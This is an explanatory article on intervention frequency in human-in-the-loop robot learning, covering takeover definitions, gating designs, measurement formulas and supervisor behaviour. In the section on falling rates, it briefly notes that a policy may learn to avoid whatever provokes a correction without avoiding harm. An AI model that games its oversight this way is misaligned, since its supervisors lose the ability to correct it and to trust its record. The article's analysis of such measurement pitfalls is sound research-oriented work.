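# How Often Humans Must Intervene: Intervention Frequency as a Measure of Safety and Efficiency in Human-in-the-Loop Learning

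## What counts as a human intervention in a learning system?

Human-in-the-loop learning is a family of methods in which a machine practises a task while a person watches and can step in. The machine may be a robot arm, a car or a program that writes software. Engineers log each time the person steps in as an intervention. They often report the frequency of interventions as a sign that the system is learning, as a measure of how much effort supervision takes, and sometimes as evidence of safety. The meaning of this frequency depends on what the person did, who decided it was time to step in, and how the learning algorithm used the intervention afterwards.

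### One session with a robot arm

A robot arm has to push a peg into a hole only slightly wider than the peg. A neural network receives pictures from a camera on the arm's wrist and outputs a small movement of the gripper several times a second. A person sits nearby with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm in any direction. On the first attempts, the arm comes down beside the hole and starts to press. The person sees that the peg is about to jam and moves the knob, and the arm follows the knob instead of the network. The person lifts the peg, lines it up with the hole and releases the knob, and the network controls the arm for the last centimetre. The computer stores the camera images and the person's movements and uses them to adjust the network. Somebody then puts the peg back where it started for the next attempt.

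The field has standard words for the parts of this scene:

- The *policy* is the rule, here the neural network, by which the system chooses its next action from what it observes.
- The *state* is the situation at one moment, which the system knows through camera images and readings of the arm's own position.
- An *action* is one command to the arm.
- An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success, failure or the time limit.
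- A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, for instance 1 when the peg is in the hole and 0 otherwise.
- *Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy what a person did in similar states.
- *Reinforcement learning* lets the policy try things out and adjusts it so that it collects more reward.

The person with the knob is the *supervisor*.

### Who acts at each moment

While the supervisor is present, the behaviour of the arm is a mixture of two policies:

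$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = g(s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s) + (1 - g(s))\,\pi_R(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the learned policy, $\pi_H$ is the human's policy, and $g(s)$ is the probability that the human is in control in state $s$, meaning that the arm executes the human's action instead of the learned policy's.

Papers define $g$ differently. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), $g$ is 1 when the human judges that the state lies outside a "permitted set" of safe states, and 0 otherwise. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) makes $g$ a probability that depends on the last several states and actions, because the people in its study seemed to react more to a stretch of poor progress than to any single bad move.

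This formula shows much of why intervention counts are hard to interpret. A log of interventions records how often $g$ switched on. That depends on how good $\pi_R$ is, but also on the supervisor's judgement, and two supervisors may judge the same policy differently. It also depends on which states come up, which the supervisor's corrections partly determine. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the human's workload as the expected value of $g$ over the states that human and robot visit together. If the supervisor always lifts the peg clear early, the policy rarely faces a jammed peg, and nobody finds out how it would handle one. The human also has more information than the policy. Kelly and colleagues include this in their version of the formula, where the human sees the full state and the policy receives only a limited observation of it. Some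 takeovers therefore respond to things the policy could not detect.

### Blocking, correcting, taking over

"Intervention" covers several different acts. The simplest is blocking, in which the supervisor stops an action without replacing it. A block indicates that something was wrong, but not what the learner should have done instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) treats stepping in to prevent catastrophic actions as a different kind of human input from demonstrating the task or scoring the policy's performance.

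A supervisor can also correct an action while the policy keeps running. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) built an interface that lets a person nudge the arm, and the system adds the nudge to the policy's action. The mixture formula does not fit this case well, because the human and the policy are in control at the same time and the executed action is a sum, $a_R + \Delta_H$. Counting these nudges requires choosing the smallest push that qualifies as an intervention.

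In a takeover, by contrast, the supervisor controls the system for some time and then hands control back. In most robotics papers, "intervention" means a takeover, as in the peg example.

Resetting the scene between episodes, such as putting the peg back, is not an intervention in the sense used here, because the policy isn't running and there is nothing to override. Resets still take the operator's time, so a session with no takeovers may have kept the operator busy after every attempt.

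The remaining case is answering the system's request for help. The supervisor's actions may look exactly like a takeover, but the system determines the timing.

### Who decides when

That difference divides the field into two designs. In a *human-gated* system the supervisor decides when to intervene. In a *robot-gated* system the machine decides when to ask. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, object to human gating because the supervisor must watch continuously, which becomes impractical once a few people look after many robots. Their own algorithm requests help under either of two conditions:

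- The state is *novel*. The algorithm trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measures how far their proposed actions disagree.
- The state is *risky*. A second network estimates the chance that the policy will finish the task from here, and risk is one minus that estimate.

Novelty alone is not enough to decide when the algorithm should request help. In the peg-insertion task, the last few millimetres above the hole are familiar because every episode passes through them, but they leave the least room for error. Once the human is in control, the algorithm takes over again only when the policy and the human roughly agree on the next action and the estimated risk has fallen below a stricter threshold than the one that triggered the request. The stricter threshold makes human takeovers fewer and longer.

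Hoque and colleagues set the trigger thresholds from a budget the user chooses in advance. With a budget of 0.1, the algorithm places each threshold at the 90th percentile of the values it has computed for the states visited so far. The frequency of requests in such a system therefore depends partly on the budget, and when requests become less frequent, one should first check whether someone lowered it.

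Both designs can also miss needed interventions. A human supervisor can look away or react late. A robot-gated system can miss one when it underestimates how novel or risky a situation is, especially if its policy is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues considered both designs for robots that keep learning after deployment and chose human gating to guarantee that tasks succeed and that people can trust the system.

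### Three jobs in one act

When the supervisor grabbed the knob, the peg didn't jam, the computer gained a few seconds of good data, and the policy's last action received a verdict. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, use all three effects. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with no reward function at all, only a person who took over when needed. The takeovers kept the robots from hitting things during training. The policy learned to copy the human's actions. And a value network $Q$, which scores actions in states, learned from the disapproval by minimising

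$$|Q(s, a_h) - B|^2 + |Q(s, a_n) + B|^2$$

on the intervention steps, with $B = 1$. The first term pulls the score of the human's action $a_h$ towards +1, and the second pulls the score of the policy's overridden action $a_n$ towards −1. Liu and colleagues use the disapproval in a simpler way: they give less weight in training to the moments just before a takeover, on the view that the robot was already going wrong there.

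Peng and colleagues also treat actions that the person let pass as acceptable. This is reasonable if the supervisor is attentive, but whenever the supervisor should have stepped in and did not, the mistake is recorded as an action the human accepted.

An intervention also doesn't always do all three jobs. Someone who takes over because the robot arm is slow supplies data and expresses disapproval but prevents no harm. An ordinary count still gives that takeover the same weight as one that prevented damage to the gripper.

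### The HG-DAgger loop

Two procedures have become the standard designs. The older one, HG-DAgger, answers a problem with plain imitation. A policy that has only copied demonstrations makes a small mistake, drifts into a state that no demonstration covered, and makes a larger mistake there. An earlier algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the half-trained policy act and collects the expert's preferred action in the states it reaches. At each time step a weighted coin toss decides whether the expert's or the policy's action goes through. Kelly and colleagues argued that this suits human experts badly. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time perceives a lag, starts to compensate, and gives worse examples. The "HG" stands for human-gated, and the fix is to give the expert uninterrupted control. The task was to weave a car between stationary cars on a two-lane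 road:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to copy 10,000 recorded actions.
2. The policy drives while the expert watches. When the car enters a region that looks unsafe, the expert turns the steering wheel and thereby takes control.
3. The expert steers back to safety. The computer records only these steps, pairing what the policy would have observed with what the expert did. It also notes the policy's "doubt" at the moment of takeover, again a measure of disagreement among several networks.
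4. The expert presses a button, and the policy drives on.
5. The new recordings join the old ones, a new policy trains on all of them, and the loop returns to step 2.

They ran five such rounds, each meant to add 2,000 recorded actions. The last round yielded fewer because the policy by then stayed out of unsafe regions without help. Here the intervention rate fell because the policy improved, but a method that learns only from takeovers runs short of new data as takeovers become rare.

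On the real test car, which drove among simulated obstacles, a second person served as safety driver, so a count of the takeovers that trained the policy would not have included every safety intervention. Kelly and colleagues add that the method does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to danger. People still use it. RLinf's software tutorial *Using HG-DAgger with Franka* applies the same loop to a robot arm running a large pretrained policy, and still saves only the expert's steps.

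### The HIL-SERL loop

The newer design feeds the corrections into reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which *Science Robotics* published in 2025, call their system HIL-SERL. One of its tasks, pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, is close to the peg: slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. The procedure runs as follows:

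1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of non-success, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart and from then on supplies the reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations, which go into a store called the demo buffer.
3. The policy starts to act. The operator can take over with a SpaceMouse at any step, more than once in an episode if necessary.
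4. The operator's steps go into both the demo buffer and a second store, the RL buffer. The policy's own steps go only into the RL buffer.
5. A separate program draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and periodically sends the new version to the arm.
6. A scripted motion or the operator resets the scene, and the loop continues until the policy stops improving.

Unlike HG-DAgger, this system learns from the policy's own attempts as well. It trains a value function $Q(s,a)$ by pulling each estimate towards

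$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The value of a success thus spreads backwards to the steps that led to it, and a quick success is worth more than a slow one, so the policy can come to prefer actions that no human showed it.

The same arithmetic probably explains why Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long interventions that complete the task, which they say make the value function too optimistic. Credit for the human's success flows back to states from which the policy alone would have failed.

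Their instructions also affect how to read an intervention count. The operator is supposed to intervene often at the start and gradually less as the policy succeeds more often and works faster. Learning goes better when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. Some of the decline in interventions therefore comes from the protocol itself. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, live correction was impractical, so they used 30 recorded demonstrations instead, and the intervention count was zero by design.

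*ReF-HIL* (2026) still uses HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL as baselines for a new method. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes a series of recent systems that combine human correction with reinforcement learning, several of them to improve large pretrained robot policies. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library, presents targeted human intervention as one reason it is practical to train on a real robot within an hour or two.

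### Three readings of a falling rate

Suppose the operator took over the arm with the peg in almost every episode at first, and in almost none an hour later. Often this is because the policy has improved, and $\pi_R$ now succeeds in the states where the human used to step in. But the operator may also have been holding back as instructed, or have grown tired or more tolerant. Running the policy without human help would show whether it has improved.

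Fewer takeovers also mean less time at the controls, but this saves labor only if the supervisor can do something else with that time. In a human-gated system, the person still has to watch constantly, and someone or something still has to put the peg back.

The intervention count gives the weakest support to the most ambitious reading, that the system has become safe enough to need less supervision. The count covers only the situations that came up in that hour and the trouble that the supervisor noticed in time. The policy may also have learned to avoid whatever provokes a correction, which need not be the same as avoiding harm. Removing the supervisor also sets $g$ to zero everywhere, including in states where a human had always taken over.

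## How is the frequency of intervention measured?

Suppose the computer next to the robot arm records at every time step whether the policy or the supervisor is in control. Five totals from that log are enough for almost every measure in use:

- $E$, the number of episodes
- $E_0$, the number of episodes in which the supervisor never took over
- $T$, the number of time steps in all episodes together
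- $H$, the number of those steps under human control
- $n$, the number of takeovers

Researchers divide these totals by one another in different ways, and the choice can decide which of two policies looks better.

### Two policies on the same task

Policies A and B each run for 10 episodes of 200 steps, so $T = 2000$ for both. With policy A, the supervisor takes over 20 times for 5 steps each time, at least once in every episode. With policy B, the supervisor takes over only 4 times, in 4 different episodes, but each takeover lasts 75 steps.

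| Measure | Formula | Unit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per episode | $n/E$ | takeovers per episode | 2 | 0.4 |
| Takeovers per hour | $n/\text{hours}$ | takeovers per hour, at 10 steps a second | 360 | 72 |
| Intervention ratio | $H/T$ | share of steps | 5% | 15% |
| Mean length of a takeover | $H/n$ | steps | 5 | 75 |
| Mean autonomous run | $(T-H)/n$ | steps | 95 | 425 |
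| Switches of control | $2n$ | switches in the whole log | 40 | 8 |
| Episodes free of intervention | $E_0/E$ | share of episodes | 0% | 60% |

Policy A looks better on the intervention ratio because its supervisor spent a third as much time at the controls as Policy B's. Policy B looks better on takeovers per episode, mean autonomous run and episodes free of intervention. A's supervisor steers very little but has to act about every ten seconds. B's supervisor leaves six out of ten episodes alone but intervenes for longer in each of the others.

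The intervention ratio cannot distinguish these patterns, because it depends only on how the two average lengths compare:

$$\frac{H}{T} = \frac{H/n}{H/n + (T-H)/n}$$

A policy that needs 5 steps of help after every 95 steps has the same intervention ratio, 5%, as one that needs 500 steps of help after every 9,500.

B's mean autonomous run is 425 steps, although no episode lasted longer than 200, because the formula divides all autonomous steps by the number of takeovers and so joins runs that were separated by the end of an episode. If every takeover fell in the middle of an episode, B's log contains 14 unbroken stretches of autonomous control with an average length of 121 steps, and A's contains 30 with an average of 63. By this measure, B's average is about twice A's, instead of more than four times. The formula is also undefined when there are no takeovers, since it divides by zero. A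 log with no takeovers is still compatible with a takeover rate above zero, and a confidence bound is needed to estimate how high that rate could be.

Which policy costs the supervisor more depends on how long it takes to change over. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden per episode as

$$\text{burden} = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of switches from policy to human, $I$ is the mean length of a takeover, and $L$ is the time lost in switching to human control and back, all in steps. Policy A costs $2(L+5)$ and policy B costs $0.4(L+75)$. The two are equal at $L = 12.5$, or 1.25 seconds at 10 steps a second. If the supervisor needs longer than that to put down other work, understand the situation and later pick the work up again, policy B is the lighter burden even though its intervention ratio is three times as high.

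A similar case arose in their own experiment, in which a simulated arm had to thread a ring over a cylinder. During training, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per episode. SafeDAgger, an older robot-gated algorithm, needed 3.89 takeovers but only 19.8 human actions. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the human once a switch counts for more than about 8 steps.

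### Which papers count what

Recent papers on robot arms mostly report the intervention ratio, which estimates the expected value of $g$, the probability that the human is in control. They calculate it over different stretches of training:

- Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, present a system called SiLRI. They divide human-controlled steps by total steps in each episode, then average the result over the latest ten episodes.
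- Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, divide the logged steps that came from a human by all logged steps, and plot the ratio over the course of training.
- Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, divide all intervention steps by all interaction steps over three complete training runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use the same division for their system, PACT.
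- Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, count human-controlled steps as a share of training steps, and separately report a ratio that includes automated help.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand with 16 joints, and the operator took over by pressing a foot pedal. For episode $i$, let $u_i$ be the human-controlled steps and $T_i$ the length. Their measure after episode $k$ pools the last five episodes:

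$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} u_i}{\sum_{i=k-4}^{k} T_i}$$

They counted steps rather than pedal presses because a brief tap and a long recovery should not count equally. That is a good reason if the goal is to measure time at the controls. It is a weaker reason if the operator was trying to do something else between takeovers, since even a brief tap interrupts that other task.

For vehicles, distance is the natural denominator, though road tests often report the inverse, miles per disengagement. Coding agents have no control steps in this sense, so the measure for them is interruptions per turn, where a turn is one round of the agent's work.

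Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, measured a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the campus of UC San Diego. They divided the distance and time in autonomous mode by the number of interventions, and did the same for manual mode. On average, the vehicle drove itself for 380 metres, or 106 seconds, and then the safety driver drove for 23 metres, or 12 seconds. The human had control for about 10.5% of the time but only 5.6% of the distance, because the vehicle moved at roughly half its autonomous speed under manual control. The "share of driving under human control" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies time or distance.

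### Success with and without help

These measures do not show whether the robot completed its task, so papers also report a success rate, which may owe much to the supervisor's interventions. In the example, policies A and B both had a 100% success rate if the supervisor rescued every bad episode.

Zhao and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the robot completes all of it without human help, and they contrast this with earlier work that counted successes whether or not a human helped. Under their rule, policy A scores 0% and policy B at most 60%.

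A supervisor's help can inflate a policy's success rate. Hoque and colleagues tested trained policies on a ring-threading task with and without a supervisor. The HG-DAgger policy succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts alone and in 20 of 20 with a supervisor available. Help can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Without a supervisor, SafeDAgger succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts and LazyDAgger, a variant designed to ask for fewer and longer interventions, in 48 of 100. With a supervisor, SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20 and LazyDAgger in only 11 of 20. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the reversal makes sense because success with help depends on whether the system asks for help at the right moments, as well as on what the policy can do.

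SiLRI's rule can also err against the policy, because one needless takeover turns a success into a non-success. Perhaps all of A's 5-step takeovers were unnecessary. The log can't settle this, because the supervisor's action replaced whatever the policy would have done next. The *unaided success rate* therefore needs its own test:

$$\text{unaided success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts completed with no intervention allowed}}{\text{all attempts in the test}}$$

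Yin and colleagues ran such a test by disabling the pedal and leaving the operator only an emergency stop. They counted timeouts, dropped objects and movements outside the workspace as failures. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested their policies at fixed intervals during training, always from the same 50 starting positions for each task, and repeated each training run three times.

The score in a test of this kind still depends on how success is defined. In one task, a robot had to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first. The baseline HIL-SERL policy scored 84%. Iavorskaia and colleagues note that it would have scored 100% if they had counted as successes the attempts in which the robot pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts.

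An episode without intervention can still be a failure. Under Zhao and colleagues' written procedure, when the robot first strays far from the task, for instance by moving away from the bin it should close, the operator leaves it alone until the episode times out. Such an episode adds nothing to the intervention ratio and counts in favour of the policy in $E_0/E$. The operator also performs the first three to five episodes entirely by hand, so the intervention ratio starts at 100% and unaided success at 0% for every method, however good the initial policy is.

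### Averages and windows

The ratio over all of training can differ greatly from the ratio over the last few episodes. If the ratio falls steadily from 60% to zero, the average is 30% and the latest value is zero. The whole-training average also depends on when the researchers stop. If the human controls 5,000 of the first 20,000 steps, the ratio is 25%. Another 20,000 steps without help would halve it to 12.5%, although the human did the same amount of work.

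Yin and colleagues report that their method reduces the operator's burden by up to 84%, and Deng and colleagues report a 57% reduction, but these figures are measured differently and do not show that the first method saves more human work. The 84% comes from one of five tasks, pulling open a drawer, where the intervention ratio in the final five-episode window was 11.3% for the baseline and 1.8% for the new method. Each method had one training run on this task, with the same operator. On the three grasping and placing tasks, both methods eventually reached zero, so the final window shows no difference, even though the new method reached zero sooner. The 57% is a reduction from 34.3% to 14.6%, averaged over five tasks and the whole of training.

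Researchers also differ in how they average across episodes. If a 50-step episode needs no help and the human controls 100 steps of a 200-step episode, averaging the two episode ratios gives 25%, while pooling the steps gives 100 out of 250, or 40%. SiLRI's smoothing averages episode ratios, and the formula of Yin and colleagues pools steps. Pooling better measures human time. The two methods give the same result when episode length is uncorrelated with the ratio, for instance when all episodes are equally long. They therefore agree in the general formula of the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), which gives every episode the same length.

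The measured frequency also depends on which episodes are counted. Hoque and colleagues counted only successful episodes, because failed ones run until the time limit and would inflate the number of actions. This is sensible for comparing how policies finish a task, but it leaves out the human effort spent on failed episodes. The method in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) keeps an episode with interventions for training only if it ends in a positive reward, so a count from that stored data would also omit interventions that didn't lead to success.

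### What counts as an intervention

UniIntervene++ has two automated helpers. One steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other runs a program written for the task. The human controlled 0.77% of the training steps on average, while human and automated help together controlled 56.04%. Lin and colleagues make this distinction clear, and 0.77% is the right figure for their claim, which is about human effort. It does not measure the share of time in which the learned policy needed help.

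The calculation usually excludes resets because they happen between episodes. If a person takes the equivalent of 50 steps to put the peg back after each of the 10 episodes, counting that time as human control raises policy A's ratio from 5% to 24% and policy B's from 15% to 32%. B's ratio is then about a third higher than A's, instead of three times as high. The higher figures give a more accurate estimate of labour cost, but the lower ones are more useful for judging the policy's competence.

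False alarms are takeovers or requests for help when the policy would have managed. If half of policy A's 20 takeovers were false alarms, the policy made 10 real errors, one per episode. In a robot-gated system, the number of false alarms depends on the thresholds, and therefore on the budget. Hoque and colleagues set the budget at 1% of steps in the ring task, and the system asked for help at 1.15% of steps because of novelty and at 0.79% because of risk. For this reason, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends that researchers report the detector's specification and the data used to calibrate it together with the rate.

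### Steps and seconds

The share of steps under human control equals the share of time only if all steps last equally long. Iavorskaia and colleagues point out that this is true in their experiments, where human and policy both acted 7 times a second. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, by contrast, describes a system that logs at a higher frequency while the human is in control, to capture corrections in fine detail. If a system logged policy B's takeovers at double frequency, the log would contain 600 human steps out of 2,300, and the ratio would be 26% instead of 15% for the same behaviour. Dividing each count of steps by its logging frequency before taking the ratio corrects for this.

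Run lengths measured in steps are also hard to compare between laboratories, because robots can act at different rates. A run of 425 steps lasts 42.5 seconds on a robot that acts 10 times a second and 8.5 seconds on one that acts 50 times a second.

### Harder tasks and busier roads

The same algorithm can need different amounts of help from one task to the next. In the PACT experiments, the intervention ratio of the baseline, HIL-SERL, ranged from 35.8% for picking up an object to 56.0% for an assembly task, with an average of 47.1% over five tasks. Tasks with higher success rates don't always need less intervention. HIL-SERL succeeded more often at pressing than at picking (85% against 67%), but its intervention ratio was also higher for pressing (43.6% against 35.8%).

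An average over tasks also gives each task the same weight, although the assembly run lasted 143 minutes and the pressing run 23. PACT's average of 32.3% is 31% below the baseline's. Weighting each task by its training time, and assuming that steps accumulate evenly, changes the averages to roughly 38% for PACT and 50% for the baseline, a reduction of about 25%. PACT's advantage is smaller in the long runs, which take up most of the operator's time.

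Intervention frequency can change with the surroundings even when the machine stays the same. The mail vehicle in San Diego drove 414 metres between interventions in the summer of 2019 and 283 metres in the autumn, with the same safety driver. Paz and colleagues attribute the drop to students returning to campus. The route also mattered. The driver often took over where the vehicle had to pass between metal bollards with about 11 centimetres to spare on each side. Paz and colleagues propose separating the results by road type, so that a vehicle doesn't appear better just because it drove on a quiet road rather than a crowded footpath.

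### Weighting by severity

The count $n/E$ does not reflect what a takeover prevented, and $H/T$ may give an averted collision less weight than a minor delay if a quick tap prevented the collision. The training objective in UniIntervene similarly subtracts a fixed penalty for every step of human intervention, whatever the intervention prevented.

A severity-weighted rate would replace the plain count with expected harm:

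$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,c_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that harm would have followed if the supervisor had not taken over for the $i$-th time, and $c_i$ is the severity of that harm. A false alarm has $p_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to the rate. Suppose each of policy A's takeovers certainly prevented a delay of severity 1, which gives A a weighted rate of 2 per episode. Suppose three of policy B's takeovers did the same, while the fourth had a 50% chance of preventing damage to the arm of severity 100. B's rate is then $(3 + 50)/10 = 5.3$, so B is the worse policy even though it had far fewer takeovers.

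Nobody observes $p_i$ or $c_i$, because the takeover prevented the outcome. The supervisor could estimate them afterwards, or researchers could restart a simulation from the same state and let the policy continue. Both methods introduce error, from judgement or modelling, and in a short record one large estimate can determine the result, as it does for policy B.

Counting interventions separately by cause is cruder but easier to check. Yin and colleagues allowed their operator to press the pedal only when the hand was about to leave its workspace, or when it had dropped or was visibly losing the object, so every takeover in their data corresponds to one of these two kinds of failure. In San Diego, a second team member noted the type of each intervention during every trip.

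### What a paper must state

Two intervention rates may not be comparable even when they are defined the same way. UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ come from the same university, and both teams counted human-controlled steps, used the same model of robot arm and the same kind of control knob, and compared their method with HIL-SERL. Yet Deng and colleagues report intervention ratios for HIL-SERL of 30.2% for inserting a tube, 30.5% for wiping a whiteboard and 49.8% for folding a towel, while Lin and colleagues report 39.65%, 63.11% and 76.57%. The operator, the starting positions or the length of training may explain the difference. A new method with a ratio of 35% on the whiteboard task would look worse than HIL-SERL by the first set of figures and much better by the second.

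For a reader to compare its rate with another, a paper needs to state at least the following:

- the raw totals $E$, $E_0$, $T$, $H$ and $n$, from which anyone can calculate the other measures
- what counted as an intervention, including whether the totals contain automated help, resets and false alarms
- the rule the supervisor followed, or the thresholds and budget of a robot-gated system
- which part of training and which episodes the figure covers, and whether the average pools steps or episode ratios
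- the control and logging frequencies, for the human and for the policy
- the task, the range of starting conditions, and the ratio of a known baseline with the same operator
- the unaided success rate from a separate test, with the number of attempts and the definition of success

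## When do people step in, and when do they fail to?

Two laboratories can report very different intervention rates for the same algorithm on similar tasks, possibly because different people were supervising. A simple equation separates the supervisor's part in the count from the policy's:

$$I = N\,p + U$$

Here $I$ is the number of interventions in the log, $N$ is the number of situations in which the policy needs help, $p$ is the probability that the supervisor acts in such a situation, and $U$ is the number of unnecessary interventions, or false alarms. The number of missed interventions is $N(1-p)$, which is not recorded in a log of takeovers.

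### Fewer interventions, more missed ones

The following figures are an illustration, not data. They compare the first month of supervision with a later month, per 1,000 episodes.

| Per 1,000 episodes | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that need help, $N$ | 100 | 60 |
| Probability that the supervisor acts, $p$ | 90% | 50% |
| Needed interventions, $Np$ | 90 | 30 |
| Unnecessary interventions, $U$ | 10 | 5 |
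| Observed interventions, $I$ | 100 | 35 |
| Missed interventions, $N(1-p)$ | 10 | 30 |

The policy needed help 40% less often, but the observed intervention rate fell by 65% and missed interventions tripled. If the supervisor had stayed as attentive as in the first month, needed interventions would have fallen from 90 to 54, so the better policy accounts for 36 of the total drop of 65 interventions. The supervisor's lower attention accounts for another 24, and a decrease in unnecessary interventions accounts for the last 5.

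With 60 situations instead of 100, the supervisor could have become less attentive, missing up to one in six, and still missed no more than 10. If the supervisor catches fewer than 83%, the better policy results in more missed interventions than the worse one.

We can't tell from a count of 35 interventions how often the supervisor steps in when needed. Even if we know that 5 of them were unnecessary, the other 30 could come from 30 situations that needed intervention, all of which the supervisor caught, or from 300, of which the supervisor caught a tenth. To interpret the intervention rate, we therefore need to know something about how supervisors behave.

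### Stalled progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people, all familiar with steering robots remotely, while HIL-SERL trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Each person supervised all three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse.

Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could also train a near-optimal reference policy for each one, with a value function $V^*(s)$ that estimates how close a state is to success. This let them compare two possible triggers for a takeover. One is a bad action, where the policy's action is worth much less than the best one available. The other is a lack of progress, where $V^*$ has not risen over the last $k$ steps.

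People let single mistakes pass and stepped in when the robot had been stuck or losing ground for a while. For every participant and every task, the robot made less progress before takeovers than at other times. Bad actions were a poor explanation for takeovers, because the policy's actions, relative to the best available, were about as good at those moments as at others.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model of the supervisor. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in $V^*$ over the last $k$ steps, then

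$$P(\text{intervene}) = \begin{cases} \alpha, & \Delta_k < \delta \\ \beta, & \Delta_k \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

The supervisor intervenes with probability $\alpha$ when recent progress is below a threshold $\delta$, and with probability $\beta$ when it is not. The researchers took $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the rates in their data and searched for the $k$ (up to 32 steps) and $\delta$ that best predicted real interventions. They then tested the model on data they had held back:

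| Model of the supervisor | Flagged moments with a real intervention | Real interventions that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the average human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

People were about twice as likely to intervene at a moment the progress model flagged as at a random one. But they left the robot alone at more than four out of five flagged moments, so much of the timing remains unexplained. The model was good enough for its main purpose of replacing people in simulated experiments. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order of success with the model as with four real supervisors.

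Participants were told to intervene when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the instructions may partly explain the study's main finding. The simulated arm also can't break anything, whereas someone watching a real gripper press down on a circuit board has a reason to act on a single bad movement. And the model uses the same parameters for all participants at all hours of the day, so it can't represent a supervisor who gets tired.

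Participants in the physical user study of *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) similarly said that they mainly looked for a robot that stood still, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored. If supervisors mostly watch for stalls, $p$ should be lower for failures that look like normal progress.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. In three of the four scenarios, the robot got stuck. In the other, it kept moving, but at an intersection it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake. The design somewhat exaggerates how often people missed it, because the mistake came near the end of the mission and each run stopped at the participant's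 first intervention, so anyone who had stepped in earlier never saw it.

### Effort and expectations

The progress model describes when people act but not what they weigh up. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from that decision. The supervisor has to decide before seeing the robot's next move, and so must compare their own action with the one they expect from the robot:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s, a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat{\pi}}[Q(s, a)] - c\big)$$

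$Q(s, a_h)$ is the value of what the human would do. The expectation is the value of what the human thinks the robot will do, based on a mental model $\hat{\pi}$ of its policy. The constant $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. This is a probit model. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the robot's mistake would be worse.

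Under this formula, the intervention rate can change while the robot stays the same. Suppose the human's action is better than the robot's by 2 units and the effort of intervening is 1. The probability of intervening is then $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If the effort rises to 3, perhaps because the supervisor is tired or busy with other work, the probability falls to 16%. If the effort stays at 1 but the supervisor has come to overestimate the robot and expects their own action to be better by only 0.5, it falls to 31%.

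Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people and a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants first watched three attempts by the initial policy. They could then take over whenever they liked, with no instructions about how often. Their intervention rate stayed around 30–40%. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

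The model uses only the current state, which fits badly with the finding that people react to a stretch of poor progress. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this and mention that a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking over. They also assume that the supervisor's mental model is accurate. This assumption is the more serious limit when interpreting an intervention rate, because a low rate is misleading when the supervisor wrongly trusts the robot.

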